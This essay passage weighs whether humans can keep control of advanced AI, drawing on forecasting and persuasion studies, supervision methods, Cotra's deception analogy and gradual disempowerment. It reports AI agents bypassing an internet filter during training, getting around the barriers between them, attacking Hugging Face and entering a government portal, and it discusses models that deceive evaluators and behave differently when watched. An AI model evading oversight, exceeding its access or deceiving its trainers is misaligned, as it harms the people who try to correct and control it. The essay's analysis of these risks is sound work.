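The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that people could get most of the help they need from AI with only short-term goals, such as writing a piece of software or designing a bridge. People can judge this work when they get it. If an AI's goal is to make a company as valuable as possible over ten years, nobody can judge its strategy until the company has followed it. Barak and Edelman doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have a significant advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

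Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence helps much with long-term planning, because the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. Better computers improve tomorrow's weather forecast a lot, but they hardly help anyone predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year. If business and politics are similar, then beyond some point a genius with a complicated plan does no better than a sensible person with a few rules of thumb. They conclude that people would lose control to a powerful AI with long-term goals only if it were also far more useful than short-term AI in several key fields. Otherwise, people using short-term AI could keep up.

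They also expect long-term AI to be harder to train. Suppose an AI gets its reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It will get through 100 steps 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

Barak and Edelman cite the Swedish army scores as evidence that leading needs less raw intelligence than medicine or law. They add that chief executives of large firms nevertheless earned three times as much as doctors. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. The scores can't show whether they do, because the army gave everyone in the top 4% the same mark. The scores also don't show how well a mind far beyond the human range would lead.

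One reader replied that an AI has to find only one long-term strategy with a big advantage, while Barak and Edelman have to rule out all of them. The distinction between short-term and long-term AI has also become less clear since they wrote. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had the short-term goal of passing a test, yet they worked on shared plans for days. That is far from running a company for ten years, but it suggests that giving an AI a short task doesn't guarantee short plans.

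### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think chance plays such a large part in both that people are already close to the best possible performance.

Forecasters usually measure their errors by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, her expected score is

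p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 60% can expect 0.22. Lower is better, so knowing the exact odds improves the score by less than 5%. But a small gap in scores can be worth a lot of money. If other people charge 60p for a bet that pays £1 if the event happens, the better forecaster gains 10p on average by buying it, and she can do it again with the next event.

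In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier contests, still beat the best AI model on its ForecastBench test. They had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against the model's 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026. Those results are a year old, and AI has improved quickly since. But catching up wouldn't refute the prediction, which is only that AI won't do meaningfully *better*. ForecastBench also mixes political questions with others, such as questions about share prices.

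The prediction about persuasion looks shakier. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold text conversations with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

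Eight hours of coaching against the AI that had beaten them did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive. The AI normally answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. But when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21p more, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

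None of this tests exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Participants gave up nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and donors had even less at stake than the £20 that Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to. The human persuaders worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned teams with tools. The effects had also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the human persuaders' effect nor any effect on donations was still detectable.

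But the results undermine the reasoning behind the prediction. If people were already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, AI couldn't have beaten world champions by so much. Narayanan and Kapoor also think human slowness is irrelevant in most fields, but in persuasion it seems to explain most of AI's lead.

An official who approves an AI's proposals is in much the same position as the participants, who could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. A ministry could partly protect its minister by limiting its AI advisers to short, slow answers, since those limits removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters.

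### Can firms supervise AI as they supervise staff?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the ordinary ways of supervising employees will mostly work for AI. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025) begins with a method that did not work well for him. A programming agent kept asking his permission to run commands he often didn't understand, until he got tired of it and gave blanket permission for many of them.

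He prefers to limit what an agent can reach. A new employee may get a key only to her own office, but a firm can't be too strict because she will do many different jobs in a week. The firm can be much stricter with AI by starting a separate copy for each task, giving that copy only the files it needs, and deleting it afterwards.

Lee's other method is to separate proposing from doing. Someone writes a proposal, and other people review it before anyone carries it out. In software firms, automatic tests check new code, then an experienced programmer reads it. The firm may then release the code to 1% of users so that the firm can undo any damage. AI could write the proposals and help with the reviews, while people kept the right to reject anything they couldn't understand.

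In 2024 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others warned that competition might force firms, governments and armies to cut back on human checking. Lee replies that checking adds relatively little time when the work is slow. If AI designs a factory in five minutes and builders need 18 months to put it up, a month of review adds less than 6% to the total time.

The calculation is very different when the whole job happens on a computer. If an agent can repair a program in ten minutes and a person takes a day to approve the repair, waiting for approval makes the job take 145 times as long. According to an MIT Sloan article for managers, human hesitation in matters such as pricing and customer queries "is not a safety feature; it is a bottleneck". So Lee is probably right about factories and hospitals, but competition could well lead online businesses to reduce human review.

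A reader objected that restricting an agent's access fails if the agent can hack its way out, and that requiring human approval fails if it can talk people into approving. Lee admits near the end of his essay that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and the reader thought his argument depended on this disbelief. Since then, about 1,200 OpenAI agents have found a way around the barriers between them, and AI has out-argued champion debaters, so both problems can arise without superintelligence. Lee did expect some organisations to supervise their agents badly and learn from it, though, and OpenAI's barriers may just have been poor.

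### An eight-year-old and a slow chief executive

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) describes a much weaker human side, an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult she can trust. She has to hire someone to run the company, manage her money and look after her. *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us* explains that she sees no CVs and can't check references, so she has to rely on an interview or work trial she makes up herself. Some applicants sincerely want to help her, while others will say whatever pleases her or want the company for themselves.

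The child stands for people who train AI, and the applicants stand for the different models that training might produce. Her trial may not help her much. Suppose 20% of the applicants are honest and pass it 90% of the time, while the other 80% pass it 95% of the time because they have worked out what she wants to see. Only 19% of those who pass are honest, so she would have had a slightly better chance of picking an honest applicant by choosing at random.

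Unlike Hanson's twelve-year-old heir, Cotra's child has no courts or police to protect her. She could hire one applicant to check on another, but both would come from the same pool.

Unlike the child in Cotra's story, real developers can run a model through thousands of trials in invented situations, look for signs of deception in its internal workings and retrain it if they dislike what they find. But if a model becomes good enough at recognising trials, more of them will only show how it behaves when it suspects someone is watching. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses the story to make this point, though it also gives reasons for hope.

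In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) imagines a controller who is a competent adult but very slow. She is the chief executive of a fast-growing company and experiences time at a fiftieth of its speed. If she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, which is ten 40-hour working weeks if nobody there rests. By the time she has read a report, it is out of date.

The chief executive's staff needn't be disloyal to get around her. In Jack Clark's summary of the story (*Import AI 435*, 2025), the company finds well-meaning ways to do so because it would otherwise spend most of its time waiting for her. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the analogy "quite persuasive". The chief executive keeps her authority, and her staff may even want what she wants, but she makes fewer and fewer of the decisions.

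Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people already use fast automatic tools for jobs such as controlling nuclear reactors, while keeping control of the whole system. That works when engineers can decide in advance what the tool should do. It is harder for the chief executive, because her company keeps facing questions she hasn't thought about yet. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues similarly that whole societies might have to settle new questions far faster than their institutions were built to.

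Aguirre sets a high standard for control. People must be able to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He also distinguishes being safe from being in control. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, he said that parents try hard to keep their children safe but aren't under their children's control. If that's right, Hinton's mother and baby are an example of safety, not control, and in a world that copied them, people would have given up control to kindly machines.

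### What OpenAI stopped, and what it noticed late

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 provided some evidence about how well a firm can control its AI. The company was able to stop its models. According to Axios, it announced in August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes how, on 20 September, an agent got past an internet filter during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools.

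A few days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits set for it. A delay gives rivals time to catch up, so these decisions are evidence that competition leaves firms some choice.

OpenAI was much slower to notice what its agents had done. It learned only in August that one of them had gained access to an Australian government portal in June. It didn't find that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. If a company's AI worked 50 times as fast as people, as in Aguirre's story, a month's delay would give the AI time to do about four years of human work.

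OpenAI was better placed than anyone else to find out, because it ran the agents and could search their records, yet it found out weeks late. Australia has far more force than OpenAI, with its police, courts and army, but it couldn't easily have switched off an agent that an American company was running.

### When the institution's staff are no longer people

Most of this assumes that institutions will remain made up mainly of people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that they may not. Firms look after people partly because they need workers and customers, and states do so partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do that work more cheaply, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. People would also find it harder to push back, because a strike or a refusal to obey achieves little if the institution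 can run without them.

This can happen without any AI rebelling. Each firm or department can sensibly decide to replace a few people, and those that refuse may lose out to those that don't. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) mentions that companies and governments might gradually cede control to AI for efficiency. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls this the "Phase 2" problem. Even if developers learn to make AI that does what they intend, people will still have to find a way to keep control of a world where AI is better than they are at nearly everything.

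Suppose the ministry has 40 physicists and replaces four of them each year with AI copies that each do the work of two physicists. After five years it has 20 physicists and 20 copies, and can do 50% more work than at the start. After ten years it has no physicists left and can do twice as much work as at the start. The ministry has become more capable each year, even though its staff could do less and less without AI. By the tenth year, nearly all the physics capability that the institution objection relies on belongs to the AI that the ministry is supposed to control.

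Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into new jobs specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. One of Lee's readers thinks a human will always be ultimately responsible unless AI systems get property rights, which he doesn't expect voters to accept. Keeping humans responsible may preserve their authority, but an owner who understands nothing about the work is like Weber's dilettante facing an expert.

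The ministry could keep six of its physicists, which would cost little compared with what it saves on the other 34. The six would need regular practice, because people who only watch a machine do a job tend to get worse at doing it. For one week a year, the ministry could switch off the copies and have the physicists run the reactor, much as hospitals test their backup generators.
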